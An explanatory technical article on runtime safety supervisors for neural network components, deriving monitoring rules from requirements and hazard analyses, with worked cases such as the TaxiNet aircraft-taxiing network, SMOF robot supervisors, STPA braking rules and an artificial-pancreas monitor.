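# Runtime safety supervisors for neural networks, derived from a requirements specification

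## What a runtime safety supervisor does

A runtime safety supervisor is a program that monitors a neural network while it is in use. It checks its observations against rules drawn from the system's written requirements. When the system breaks a rule, the supervisor rejects the network's output, corrects it, or hands control to a simpler controller. Engineers build supervisors for aircraft, cars and robots, where a wrong answer can kill someone and where a network often does a job that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image.

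A neural network component is a trained network that does one job inside a larger system. A requirement states what the system or one of its components must or must not do, and the specification is the full set of requirements, written in prose or in a formal language. A runtime monitor is a program that observes a running system and reports whether a given rule holds. A safety supervisor is a runtime monitor that can also reject, correct or override what the network does. The fallback is the simpler behaviour the system switches to when the supervisor intervenes, such as braking to a halt. Ground truth is the real state of the world, which determines whether the network's output is right or wrong. The supervisor has no direct access to ground truth, only to sensor readings and the network's output.

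A sensor such as a camera produces an image, and the network turns the image into an estimate or a decision. The supervisor receives that output, often together with the image and readings from other sensors, and checks whether its rules hold. If they do, the output goes to the actuators (the steering, the brakes), usually through a conventional controller. If a rule fails, the fallback's command goes to the actuators instead. The vehicle moves, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats.

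The supervisor can monitor more than the network's outputs. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the aerospace company Collins, lists three other things to monitor: the network's inputs, its internal activations, and the state of the whole vehicle, such as its position on the runway. The supervisor also doesn't have to sit directly behind the network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) places it between the main controller and the machine, and treats its design as a separate task so that the controller can be designed for performance and the supervisor for safety.

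### Why checking before release is not enough

Safety engineers normally determine whether software is safe before anyone relies on it. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), they analyse the hazards, write safety requirements that address them, build the system to those requirements, and then verify that it meets them. Cofer summarises DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, as requiring engineers to show that the program implements its requirements and does nothing else. They derive test cases from the requirements, run them, and measure which code the tests exercised. They must explain any code that no test reached, because a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for.

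This method does not work for a network that learned its job from examples. The network's code is generic arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that an engineer cannot trace back to requirements. Measuring code coverage does not help either, since processing a single image typically executes the whole program. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of executed statements, but Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) object in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that neurons lack the clear meaning of program variables, so a high count may have nothing to do with the property under test.

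A deeper problem is that learned components lack a written functional specification. The National Academies observe that training examples take its place, and that these are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the network interpolates sensibly between the examples, and sometimes it does not. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann ran a runway-following network in a flight simulator at different times of day. Its training images were all from nine in the morning. The system performed satisfactorily through the morning and better around noon, but in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway and the system effectively stopped working, a fault no reviewer could have found by reading the code.

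Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, add that traditional safety engineering relies on a human operator who can take over, deterministic behaviour, and a well-defined operating context. Automated emergency braking already works without a human fallback because it has to act faster than any driver could.

With a supervisor, engineers try to show that a much smaller program will keep the network's mistakes from doing harm, rather than that the network is always right. The safety argument then depends on that program, so *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) says the monitor must have a specification that engineers can implement correctly and a higher level of assurance than the function it monitors. Cofer leaves open whether the monitor and the backup will be easier to verify than the network. One practitioner interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when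 specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) disliked the arrangement because it moves responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor. The design is meant to do this, but the objection is a serious one when the monitor is as hard to verify as the model.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with 24 layers that takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels from a camera on the aircraft. The network outputs the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance in metres from the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the centre line. A conventional controller uses these errors to steer the aircraft, the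 aircraft moves, and the camera supplies the next image.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives an explicit steering law for a simulated version of the task. With *p* for the estimated cross-track position and θ for the estimated heading error, the steering angle is

φ = −0.74*p* − 0.44θ

An aircraft to one side of the line steers back towards it. But if the network returns zero for both quantities, the steering angle is also zero and the aircraft rolls straight ahead, whatever its actual position.

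Boeing supplied two safety requirements for the study by Păsăreanu and colleagues. The first is that the aircraft shall never leave the taxiway, which they take to mean that the cross-track error never exceeds 8 metres on either side. The second is that it shall never turn more than 35 degrees from the centre line, because manoeuvring back would be hard. Boeing's main requirement was stricter in another TaxiNet study, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), where the aircraft had to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. That limit would be far harder to supervise, since ordinary measurement error could use up most of the margin.

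A supervisor that stopped the aircraft whenever the network's cross-track output exceeded 8 metres would be a poor way to enforce the 8-metre requirement. The requirement concerns the aircraft's true position, and the output is an estimate of it that was wrong by 1.185 metres on average over the 11,108 test images. An aircraft 8.5 metres from the line could easily produce an output of 7.3 metres, and the supervisor would not stop it.

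The average also hides the worst cases. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the taxiway into five bands and count how often the network puts an image in the wrong one. In 1,027 of the test images, the aircraft was in one of the two outermost bands, between 4.8 and 8 metres from the centre line. The network never confused left with right, but it placed 303 of these images (nearly 30%) in the central band, within 1.6 metres of the line. A rule that relies on the network's own output is subject to errors of this kind.

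The supervisor should therefore also monitor information that is independent of the network. In the taxiing demonstration that Cofer presents, three conventional programs estimate the cross-track error without using the network. One uses GPS velocity, one detects the centre line with classical image processing, and one uses inertial measurements. The supervisor uses whichever estimate is currently most trustworthy and issues one of three commands, NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some needless halts. To provoke failures, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the supervisor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The team chose the scenarios, so the demonstration shows that the arrangement can work but does not measure how often it would.

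### From safety bags to network supervisors

Runtime safety supervisors are older than deep learning. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) places them in fault tolerance, the branch of dependability engineering that accepts that some faults will remain in a system and tries to stop them from causing a catastrophe. Earlier engineers called such monitors safety kernels, safety managers or safety bags, and kept them simple so that they would seldom fail. These monitors checked the system's decisions but mostly assumed that its perception of its surroundings was correct, which is reasonable when the system relies on, say, a laser that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. When a neural network handles perception, the supervisor has to check the network's output as well.

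In an early example from 2007, Cristofer Englund and Antanas Verikas used a neural network to control the ink feed of a newspaper press. A monitor compared the predicted output of the process with the measured output. When the two diverged, it switched to a traditional controller, which brought the press back into range. A decade later, ASTM issued F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft containing functions too complex to verify. It pairs such a function with a monitor and an assured fallback.

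In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to deep networks in cars. ISO 26262, the safety standard for automotive software, requires several techniques that do not transfer to neural networks, such as source code review, so they concluded that some form of supervision during operation was necessary. They proposed a supervisor that continuously checks whether the input resembles the training data. When it does not, the supervisor redirects execution to a "safe track", a separate path written without machine learning, on which the vehicle continues with reduced capability. Because the safe track is conventional software, engineers can develop and certify it by the usual methods.

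The paper acknowledges that it is not obvious that a supervisor helps if it is itself a deep network. It does not rule out such supervisors, because independent redundancy is a respectable safety technique, but it leaves open whether they add any safety.

Their supervisor responds to unfamiliar input but does not check whether a requirement is met. Ferreira and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar input may be harmless and that a network can misread a familiar one. A supervisor derived from a requirements specification can keep the 2019 architecture, including the safe track, and add triggers for when the aircraft is too close to the edge or has pointed away from the centre line for too long.

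### Missed violations and false alarms

A supervisor can fail in two ways. It can miss a violation and let a dangerous output reach the actuators, or it can raise a false alarm and intervene when the output was safe. False alarms reduce the system's availability, meaning its ability to do its job.

Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard to TaxiNet that inspects neuron values inside the network for patterns associated with large errors. When the guard rejects an image, the system reads the camera again, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive rejections. The guard passed 9,125 of the 11,108 test images and rejected 1,983. Their tables imply that, with heading divided into three bands, the network had the heading right in 840 of the rejected images and wrong in 1,143. Another 2,190 images with wrong headings passed. The guard therefore stopped about a third of the heading errors, and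 heading accuracy rose from 70 per cent on all the test images to 76 per cent on those that passed. Not all of the 840 are false alarms, because the guard was also looking for position errors and for heading errors too small to change the band.

A stricter supervisor accepts fewer inputs that it should reject, but it also rejects more that it should accept. Henriksson and colleagues measured this on an image classifier, using a simple supervisor that rejects an image when the network's confidence is low. They mixed 10,000 familiar test images with 10,000 from a different collection.

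| Setting of the supervisor | Familiar images rejected | Foreign images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5% | 28.4% |
| Very strict | 95% | 99.8% |
| Strict enough to catch every foreign image | 100% | 100% |

Even the very strict setting let about 22 foreign images through, and stopping them all meant rejecting every image. Another supervisor in the same study avoided this trade-off, perfectly separating sunny motorway scenes from foggy ones, though the fog was simulated and all the motorway scenes came from the same simulator.

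Timing involves the same compromise. He and Schumann let their monitor tolerate short, infrequent breaches because otherwise it raises too many false alarms. Under one of their rules, an aircraft already near the right edge of the runway must not keep pointing further right for an extended time, such as ten seconds. Whether ten seconds is safe depends on how much room the aircraft has. An aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second and pointing 5 degrees off the centreline drifts sideways at about 0.44 metres per second. On TaxiNet's taxiway, it would go from 4.8 metres to the 8-metre limit in a little over seven seconds, so an alarm after ten seconds would come too late.

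Recent results still show a trade-off between rejecting errors and keeping the system available. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combined three kinds of monitor on a vision-based landing system. Together they correctly rejected about half of the sources of network error. Their availability cost, which scores how much the monitors' interventions reduce the system's ability to carry out its mission, was about 0.3.

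Bensalem and colleagues describe the extreme case of a supervisor that rejects every input, which makes the supervised network safe but its performance bad. In the taxiing example, such a supervisor would hold the aircraft at its stand all day. This would be useless, but it would satisfy both of Boeing's safety requirements, because the aircraft would never leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees.

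Safety requirements alone therefore cannot distinguish a good supervisor from a useless one. The specification must also state what the system is meant to do. He and Schumann require the aircraft to maintain a minimum speed and reach the end of the runway within a reasonable time, and Cofer pairs the goal of staying on the runway with the goal of minimising unnecessary stops. A supervisor's permissiveness is the degree to which it leaves safe behaviour alone. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* proposes considering the system's desired tasks when choosing the monitor's interventions.

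Even a supervisor that rejects everything is safe only if its fallback is safe. An aircraft is safe parked at its stand, but it may not be if it halts on an active runway. Rueß and Burton similarly note that a car making an emergency stop at the wrong moment can cause severe harm.

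## From hazard analysis to safety rules

Boeing gave the TaxiNet researchers two finished numerical requirements. Most engineers who build a supervisor start instead with a machine and a list of things it might do wrong. They identify a hazard, state what the whole system must do to avoid it, and derive requirements for individual components. Then they choose variables the supervisor can observe, set thresholds for them, and decide which interventions the supervisor may use when a variable crosses its threshold.

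Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, used this approach for a four-wheeled robot being developed by the French company Sterela to measure the brightness of runway lamps at night. One hazard is that the robot drives into a forbidden part of the airfield, so the system requirement is that it never enters a prohibited zone. The supervisor can enforce this rule only if the robot's estimate of its own position is trustworthy, so localisation needs a requirement too. The observable variable is the distance to the prohibited zone. The threshold is a distance at which the robot still has room to stop, and the only available intervention is a full stop.

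Other hazards are harder to express as observable conditions. In an emergency landing, for example, the robot might be unable to clear the runway, which no sensor measures. The first plan was for the robot to drive itself away, which would have required engineers to certify the navigation, battery, sensors and actuators. Masson proposed that the operator fetch the robot instead. The operator can only do so if the robot keeps reporting its position, so the rule became that the robot must not move while communication is down. According to Masson, no method exists for this kind of reformulation, and it depends on the expertise of whoever does it.

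### Finding the hazards

Masson was extending SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework of the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, which Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) presented in *SMOF*. SMOF starts with a hazard analysis called HAZOP-UML. HAZOP is an established technique for asking what would happen if each step of a process deviated from the plan, and UML is a standard notation for software diagrams. Analysts draw each mission as a sequence of messages between operator and robot, then apply guide words such as "no" or "other than" to every message.

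The analysts applied the guide words "other than" to the message "load map" and identified a case in which the operator loads the wrong map. The robot plans its route from that map and may drive through a prohibited zone. A supervisor that took the zone boundaries from the same map would have the same error, so the analysts also recommended marking the zones on the ground.

For the Sterela robot, the procedure generated 1,623 deviations. The analysts found 97 with some degree of severity and condensed them into ten hazards. They assigned five to operating rules (for example, the control tower must confirm which runway the robot will check) and one to the robot's mechanical structure. They assigned the remaining four to the supervisor: excessive speed, inability to free the runway, entry into a prohibited zone, and collision.

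The analysts then restate each of the supervisor's hazards as a safety invariant, a logical formula over observable variables that must always hold. A state that violates the invariant is catastrophic, and SMOF treats it as irreversible. A warning state is one from which the system could reach a catastrophic state in one step. If the invariant is that speed stays below a maximum, speeds just under the maximum are warning states and lower speeds are safe. The supervisor intervenes in the warning states, so the margin between the warning threshold and the catastrophe must be wide enough for the intervention to work.

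### Calculating the margin

Engineers size the margin by a worst-case analysis of the machine's dynamics and the supervisor's reaction time. In a constructed example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle and the supervisor's intervention is to brake. The distance it needs is

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes take effect, and the second is the braking distance. At 19.4 metres per second (70 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², this gives

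19.4 × 0.5 + 19.4² ÷ (2 × 8) = 9.7 + 23.5 = 33.2 metres

The rule must therefore fire when the obstacle is about 33 metres away. Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a good deal:

| Constructed case | Distance at which the rule must fire |
|---|---|
| As above | 33 m |
| Speed of 9.7 m/s | 11 m |
| Delay of 1 second | 43 m |
| Slippery road, deceleration of 4 m/s² | 57 m |
| Pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.4 m/s | 37 m |

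With a fixed threshold of 33 metres, the car would brake too late on the slippery road, and at half the speed it would keep braking for obstacles it could easily avoid. The threshold should therefore vary with speed. The delay must cover everything that happens before the car slows, including the interval between two checks and the time the network takes to process an image. If the distance sensor can overestimate by 2 metres, the engineers must also add 2 metres to the threshold.

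The margin also depends on assumptions about the surroundings. Sterela calculated the threshold for its collision rule by assuming that an obstacle moves at no more than 5 km/h, a pedestrian's pace. This was reasonable because an operating rule bars other vehicles from the runway while the robot works. If someone breaks that rule, the margin is wrong even though the supervisor is working as designed.

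Some hazards may have no margin. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* sets out the conditions under which engineers can define one and proposes an alternative for other cases, using a robotic walking frame as its example.

### Choosing the interventions with a model checker

Once the engineers have an invariant and a margin, they must decide which interventions to apply in each warning state. SMOF automates this step. Its first industrial case was a Kuka robot, a mobile platform with an arm that picks up objects in a factory where people also work. The hazard analysis produced 13 invariants, and a supervisor could handle seven of them. One is that the arm must not extend beyond the platform while the platform moves faster than a set limit.

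The model for this invariant has six states, combining three speed values (low, within the margin, and at or above the limit) with two arm positions (folded or extended). The only catastrophic state is the one in which the platform is at or above the speed limit with the arm extended.

The engineers describe each intervention by its effect and the conditions under which it works. For example, braking prevents the speed from rising into the next band, but only if the supervisor brakes as soon as the speed enters the margin. If it brakes later, too little of the margin may remain.

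SMOF then searches for a strategy, which is an assignment of interventions to warning states. It tests candidates with NuSMV, a model checker, which is a program that examines every behaviour a finite model allows. A strategy has to meet two demands, which SMOF writes in a temporal logic for branching futures:

- Safety: AG ¬*cata*. On every possible path, at every moment, the state is not catastrophic.
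- Permissiveness: AG EF *s*, for every non-catastrophic state *s*. Wherever the system has got to, some path still leads to *s*.

The second demand excludes a supervisor that simply keeps the brakes on.

If braking is the only intervention, no strategy for the Kuka robot is both safe and permissive. Once the platform is above the speed limit, a folded arm could extend at any moment, and the brakes could not prevent it. To keep the robot safe, the supervisor would have to brake whenever the speed entered the margin, even with the arm folded, so the robot could never travel fast.

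Machin and Masson's remedy was a second intervention, which stops a folded arm from extending. SMOF then finds exactly one strategy:

| Platform speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No intervention | No intervention |
| Within the margin | Block the arm | Brake |
| At or above the limit | Block the arm | Catastrophic state |

The robot can now drive fast with its arm folded and use its arm at low speed.

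SMOF handles each invariant separately, so the engineers must then combine the strategies and check that they never issue contradictory commands, such as braking and accelerating at once. The four rule sets for the Sterela robot passed this check. These proofs are all about the model, and they hold for the real robot only if the margin is wide enough, the sensors read correctly and the interventions work as described.

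### When no rule set meets both demands

If the search fails, the engineers can let the supervisor observe more, give it more interventions, relax the permissiveness requirement, or relax the safety requirement.

Masson relaxed the permissiveness requirement for the prohibited-zone rule. A full stop near a zone violates the original requirement because the robot is stuck there and can no longer reach the states in which it is far away. The weaker version, EF *s*, requires only that each state be reachable from the starting state. The full stop satisfies it, but somebody then has to walk out and move the robot.

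This relaxation is crude because it applies to every state at once and does not show engineers which abilities the robot has lost. Masson therefore developed a way to require reachability only for the states that the robot's tasks need. For example, if the Kuka robot never needs to exceed the speed limit, braking alone is enough and nobody has to build a reliable arm lock. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* reports that when SMOF finds no solution, the generic permissiveness requirement is often the reason.

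Relaxing permissiveness did not help with collisions, because the Sterela robot has to work inside its own warning zone to pass its sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps. Masson's solution required a third laser scanner, to tell low lamps from people, and a new intervention that stops the robot from steering towards the lamps. The supervisor applies this intervention the whole time the robot is measuring.

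The collision rule was also too large for the tool. A realistic model had 94 warning states, and the thorough search did not finish in a reasonable time. A faster search ended after four minutes without a solution. Masson then wrote a strategy by hand, based on a simpler model, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and permissive. Even when the search fails, the model checker can still verify a rule that a person has proposed.

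Relaxing the safety invariant is the least attractive option. The Kuka robot carries open-topped boxes, which it must not tilt beyond a certain angle. The supervisor could stop the arm from rotating, but it could not stop an already tilted gripper from picking up a box, so no strategy was safe. The engineers first weakened the invariant to allow tilting in the storage area, where the industrial partner considered spilled parts less dangerous because they would fall from a low height. A later analysis showed that a lock on the gripper would have made the original invariant enforceable.

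### Listing unsafe control actions

A second route from hazards to rules is STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Its central idea is that whether a command is safe depends on the context. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a simulated emergency-braking system. The analysis starts with the losses to prevent, such as injury in a collision, and the hazards that lead to them, such as an unsafe distance to the object ahead. It then identifies, for each command, when it would be hazardous to omit the command, give it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for the wrong length of time.

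The resulting list of hazards includes both failing to brake when an object approaches and braking when nothing is in the way. A false alarm therefore counts as a hazard in this analysis, whereas SMOF deals with needless interventions through permissiveness.

The team then worked out how each unsafe action could arise. In one scenario, the emergency brake engages but the speed controller keeps the throttle open. The speed controller must therefore release the throttle whenever the braking status is not zero. The corresponding rule needs only two observable variables, the braking status and the throttle. A second rule requires that the braking status not be zero while the car is decelerating sharply.

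To test the rules, the team corrupted the status signal. The car accelerated against its brakes, and the distance to the object ahead fell to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The first rule did not detect the fault, because the speed controller was responding correctly to the status it received. The second rule detected it well before the distance became unsafe. The test provides little evidence about unforeseen faults, because the team had already anticipated the one it injected, but it does show that a correct rule can miss a failure if it relies on the wrong signal.

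### Taking thresholds from data

The braking formula works because engineers know how cars decelerate. For other systems, they know which way a variable must move to become dangerous, but not how far. One example is an artificial pancreas, which reads a diabetic patient's blood glucose and sets the rate of an insulin pump. In *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues took the structure of their rules from an STPA-style hazard analysis and the thresholds from data.

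The two hazards are too much insulin and too little. The context consists of the patient's glucose level, the insulin still active in the body, and whether each is rising or falling. The controller can increase, decrease, stop or maintain the insulin rate. By going through the combinations, the team arrived at 12 rules. One of them reads, in words:

If glucose is below target and falling, and active insulin is above β and not falling, then maintaining the current rate is unsafe.

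Everything in this rule except the number β comes from medical knowledge. Patients differ too much for a single value of β to suit them all. When the team injected the same kinds of fault into the controllers of ten simulated patients, the share of faults that led to a hazard ranged from 6.7% for one patient to 92.4% for another. The team therefore collected simulated runs that ended in a hazard and set each threshold as close to those runs as possible while still classifying them as unsafe. A looser threshold would raise more false alarms.

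The study used two existing controllers, each with its own patient simulator, and ten patient profiles per simulator. The team injected 882 faults per patient, for a total of 17,640 runs, each covering 12.5 hours without a meal. More than a third of the runs ended in a hazard. The team compared its monitor with several others, including one based on medical guidelines, one that predicts glucose from a physiological model, and a recurrent neural network. The F1 score combines missed hazards and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect.

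| Monitor | Hazards missed, simulator 1 | F1, simulator 1 | Hazards missed, simulator 2 | F1, simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 32% | 0.72 | under 1% | 0.75 |
| Glucose prediction | 34% | 0.71 | 2% | 0.96 |
| Recurrent neural network | 6% | 0.81 | 6% | 0.95 |
| The 12 rules, thresholds not learned | 30% | 0.81 | 4% | 0.89 |
| The 12 rules, learned thresholds | 2% | 0.96 | 3% | 0.97 |

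Learning the thresholds made a large difference in the first simulator. In the second, glucose prediction did almost as well as the learned thresholds. The paper's headline figure, an F1 score up to 4.7 times higher than a baseline's, comes from a separate driving experiment in which the baseline missed 90% of the hazards. In that experiment, the recurrent network scored slightly higher than the rules, 0.99 against 0.97.

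The source of the data mattered as much as the method. Thresholds learned only from fault-free runs missed 27% of the hazards, while those learned from other patients missed 8% and raised false alarms 8% of the time. The best results needed data from faulty runs with the individual patient, which nobody can responsibly collect from a real person. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may be difficult to transfer from a simulated patient to a real one.

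They also tested the monitor on six months of records from 168 real patients. Its F1 score was 0.86, and it predicted 99.5% of the episodes of very high or very low glucose. A supervisor also has to prevent the hazards it predicts. An earlier version of the work, *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou and Ahmed, 2021), reported that intervening prevented the hazard in 54% of cases.

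A learned threshold gives weaker assurance than a calculated one. Anyone can check the 33 metres against the stated speed, delay and deceleration, whereas β depends on which faults the team thought to inject. The pancreas monitor also assumes that its sensor readings are correct, an assumption that a supervisor for a perception network cannot make.

### Tracing a requirement down to a learned component

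When the component is a perception network, engineers have to specify how good its output must be for the whole system to stay safe. At the University of York, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues attempted this in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025) for a system that keeps a car in the centre of a motorway lane. A network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates the car's sideways offset from them, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 metres per second in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

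| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole system | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in the sideways offset does not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames; the tracker does not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 s |
| Learned component | The 0.66 m limit applies to both lane boundaries; fewer than 94 consecutive frames pass without a detection |
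| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; mean squared error of correct detections below 0.66 m |

Recall is the share of real markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real. The requirements count consecutive frames because a single missed marking is harmless but a long run of them is not. The 94 frames correspond to 0.94 seconds, which implies a camera rate of 100 frames per second. At that rate, the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels about 44 metres.

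The upper levels connect well, but the last step is weaker. Under the team's model of how errors persist from frame to frame, at most 2.7% of frames could be wrong, which requires an accuracy of at least 0.973. The team then chose 0.889 as a practical lower bound, citing validation results and other safeguards in the system. This lower bound permits about four times as many wrong frames. The paper leaves the full derivation to later work.

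The limit on squared error is also flawed, because it allows a larger error than the 0.66 metres that the requirement is supposed to guarantee. Squared error is measured in square metres, and a mean of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres. A reader can find this mistake because the requirements are written out level by level, and it would be much harder to find if there were only an accuracy target.

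The York team undertook the study because existing guidance does not explain how to carry out this step. AMLAS, a widely used method for arguing that a learned component is safe, tells engineers to write safety requirements for the component but not how to specify them. In their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) found the same omission in SACE, the companion method for whole autonomous systems. Neither method explains in detail how to structure such requirements, judge whether they are good enough, or demonstrate that they follow from the requirements above them. Shahbeigi and Hawkins call this "a significant gap".

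According to the survey, the gap probably cannot be closed completely, since nobody can fully define a concept such as "pedestrian". It recommends partial specifications, with monitoring during operation to cover what they leave out. In 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* still listed translating system safety properties into criteria for a learned component as an open challenge.

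Some researchers now want to automate part of the derivation. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) describes a pipeline that breaks driving safety goals into subgoals, translates these into rules, and keeps only those that pass verification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that large pretrained models could draft monitoring rules from written requirements, if engineers check every draft against the property it came from.

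## Which requirements can be checked in operation

Some requirements follow correctly from the hazards but cannot be checked while the system runs, such as "The network shall detect every pedestrian." Suppose the network receives a camera image and returns an empty list of pedestrians. That output is dangerously wrong if someone is crossing the road. The supervisor has only the image and the empty list, so to check the list it would have to find pedestrians in the image itself, which is the network's job.

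Conventional safety monitors avoid this problem by using a second, simpler source of observation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that such a source is particularly hard to find for computer vision, because there is no straightforward alternative to a deep network.

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues conclude in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that engineers generally cannot characterise a violation precisely and must find a measurable surrogate for each requirement. They add that surrogates make monitors easier to test, since a tester may only need to show that the monitor reacts to, say, artificially altered images. But this only shows that the monitor measures its surrogate, and testers still need ground truth to check whether the surrogate tracks the requirement.

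### Five kinds of requirement

Not every requirement refers to ground truth. The table sorts requirements by what a check needs.

| What the requirement concerns | Example | Can a single output violate it? | What the supervisor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relation between known inputs and outputs | A network controlling an insulin pump must not raise the rate while measured glucose is below target | Yes | The requirement itself |
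| The operating environment | The scene must be bright enough for the camera | No, it concerns the input | Average brightness of the image |
| Consistency over time or with another sensor | A pedestrian must not turn into a cyclist from one image to the next | No, it takes two observations | The requirement itself |
| Correctness against ground truth | The network must detect every pedestrian | Yes, but the supervisor cannot tell | A proxy, such as agreement with another sensor |
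| An error rate over many cases | The network must find more than 91% of lane markings | No | A proxy, such as a change in the inputs since testing |

In the insulin example, the supervisor has both the input and the output that the requirement relates, so it can check each output immediately and sometimes correct it. Perception requirements seldom take this form because the value of a single pixel, unlike a glucose level, is rarely useful in a rule.

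*An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on image brightness. If the data requirements state a minimum brightness for recognising an object, a monitor can compute the average brightness of each image and raise an alarm when it falls below that minimum. Average brightness is only a rough guide to whether an object is visible, since a bright image can contain a pedestrian in deep shadow. An alarm means the network is working outside its specified conditions, though its output may still be correct.

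In interviews for *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), one engineer described a road user whose classification changed from pedestrian to cyclist. Another expected a car's radar to pick up something at all times, and used statistics on its expected readings to detect faults. Checks like these need no ground truth, because a contradiction proves that at least one observation is wrong, although it does not show which one. They also miss stable errors, such as a network overlooking the same pedestrian in every image.

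Engineers can sometimes replace a correctness requirement with a coarser one that another sensor can check. A laser scanner may be unable to tell a pedestrian from a rubbish bin, but it can report that something is in the braking path. The engineers could then require the network to report an object wherever the scanner finds one. This check catches a missed pedestrian only if the scanner detects the person, and it does not show that the network has labelled the object correctly. Other substitutes are themselves learned from data.

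Error rates pose a different problem. Bensalem and colleagues define the error rate of a network *N* as

*G* = Σ 1{*N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)} × *O*(*x*)

The sum runs over all possible inputs *x*. The first factor is 1 if the network's answer differs from the true answer *f*(*x*) and 0 otherwise, and *O*(*x*) is the probability of meeting that input in use. The result is equated with the probability of failure on demand, a reliability measure from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. Computing it requires both the true answers and the frequency of each input. Before release, engineers can estimate it from labelled examples, though confirming a low rate takes many of them. If a network makes no errors on *n* independent, representative cases, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes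 about 3,000 labelled cases without an error.

Labels are missing in operation, so developers use drift as a proxy for the error rate (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, 2025). Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the inputs or of the model's predictions. A drift alarm indicates that conditions have changed, but the error rate may or may not have risen. The alarm also comes too late to stop any particular bad output.

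A supervisor can check only some of the York team's lane-keeping requirements in operation. It can use a counter to enforce the rule that fewer than 94 consecutive frames pass without a detection, because this needs only the network's outputs. It cannot check the rule that the sideways error must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, because that requires knowing the true offset in each frame.

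### Working back from the whole system

A requirement that every output be correct often asks for more than safety needs. An aircraft on a taxiway is safe as long as the network's outputs lead the controller to steer it safely, even if the outputs themselves are wrong. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate which outputs those are without analysing the network at all. They model the controller and the aircraft as a machine with a finite number of states, leave out the camera and the network, and proceed as follows:

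1. They check that the aircraft stays safe when every estimate is correct. Any violation at this stage is a fault in the controller or the aircraft model.
2. They let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and mark the states in which the aircraft breaks a safety requirement.
3. They work backwards from the marked states. The network cannot stop the aircraft from moving once the controller has issued a command, so a state that leads to a violation by movement alone is marked too. The search goes back until it reaches an estimate that could have been different.
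4. For each true state of the aircraft, they forbid the estimates that lead to a marked state and permit all the others.

The result is called the weakest assumption. If *M* is the model of the controller and aircraft, *P* the safety property and *A* the assumption, then for any perception component *N*:

*M* combined with *N* satisfies *P* if and only if *N* satisfies *A*

"Weakest" means that the assumption forbids nothing that safety allows.

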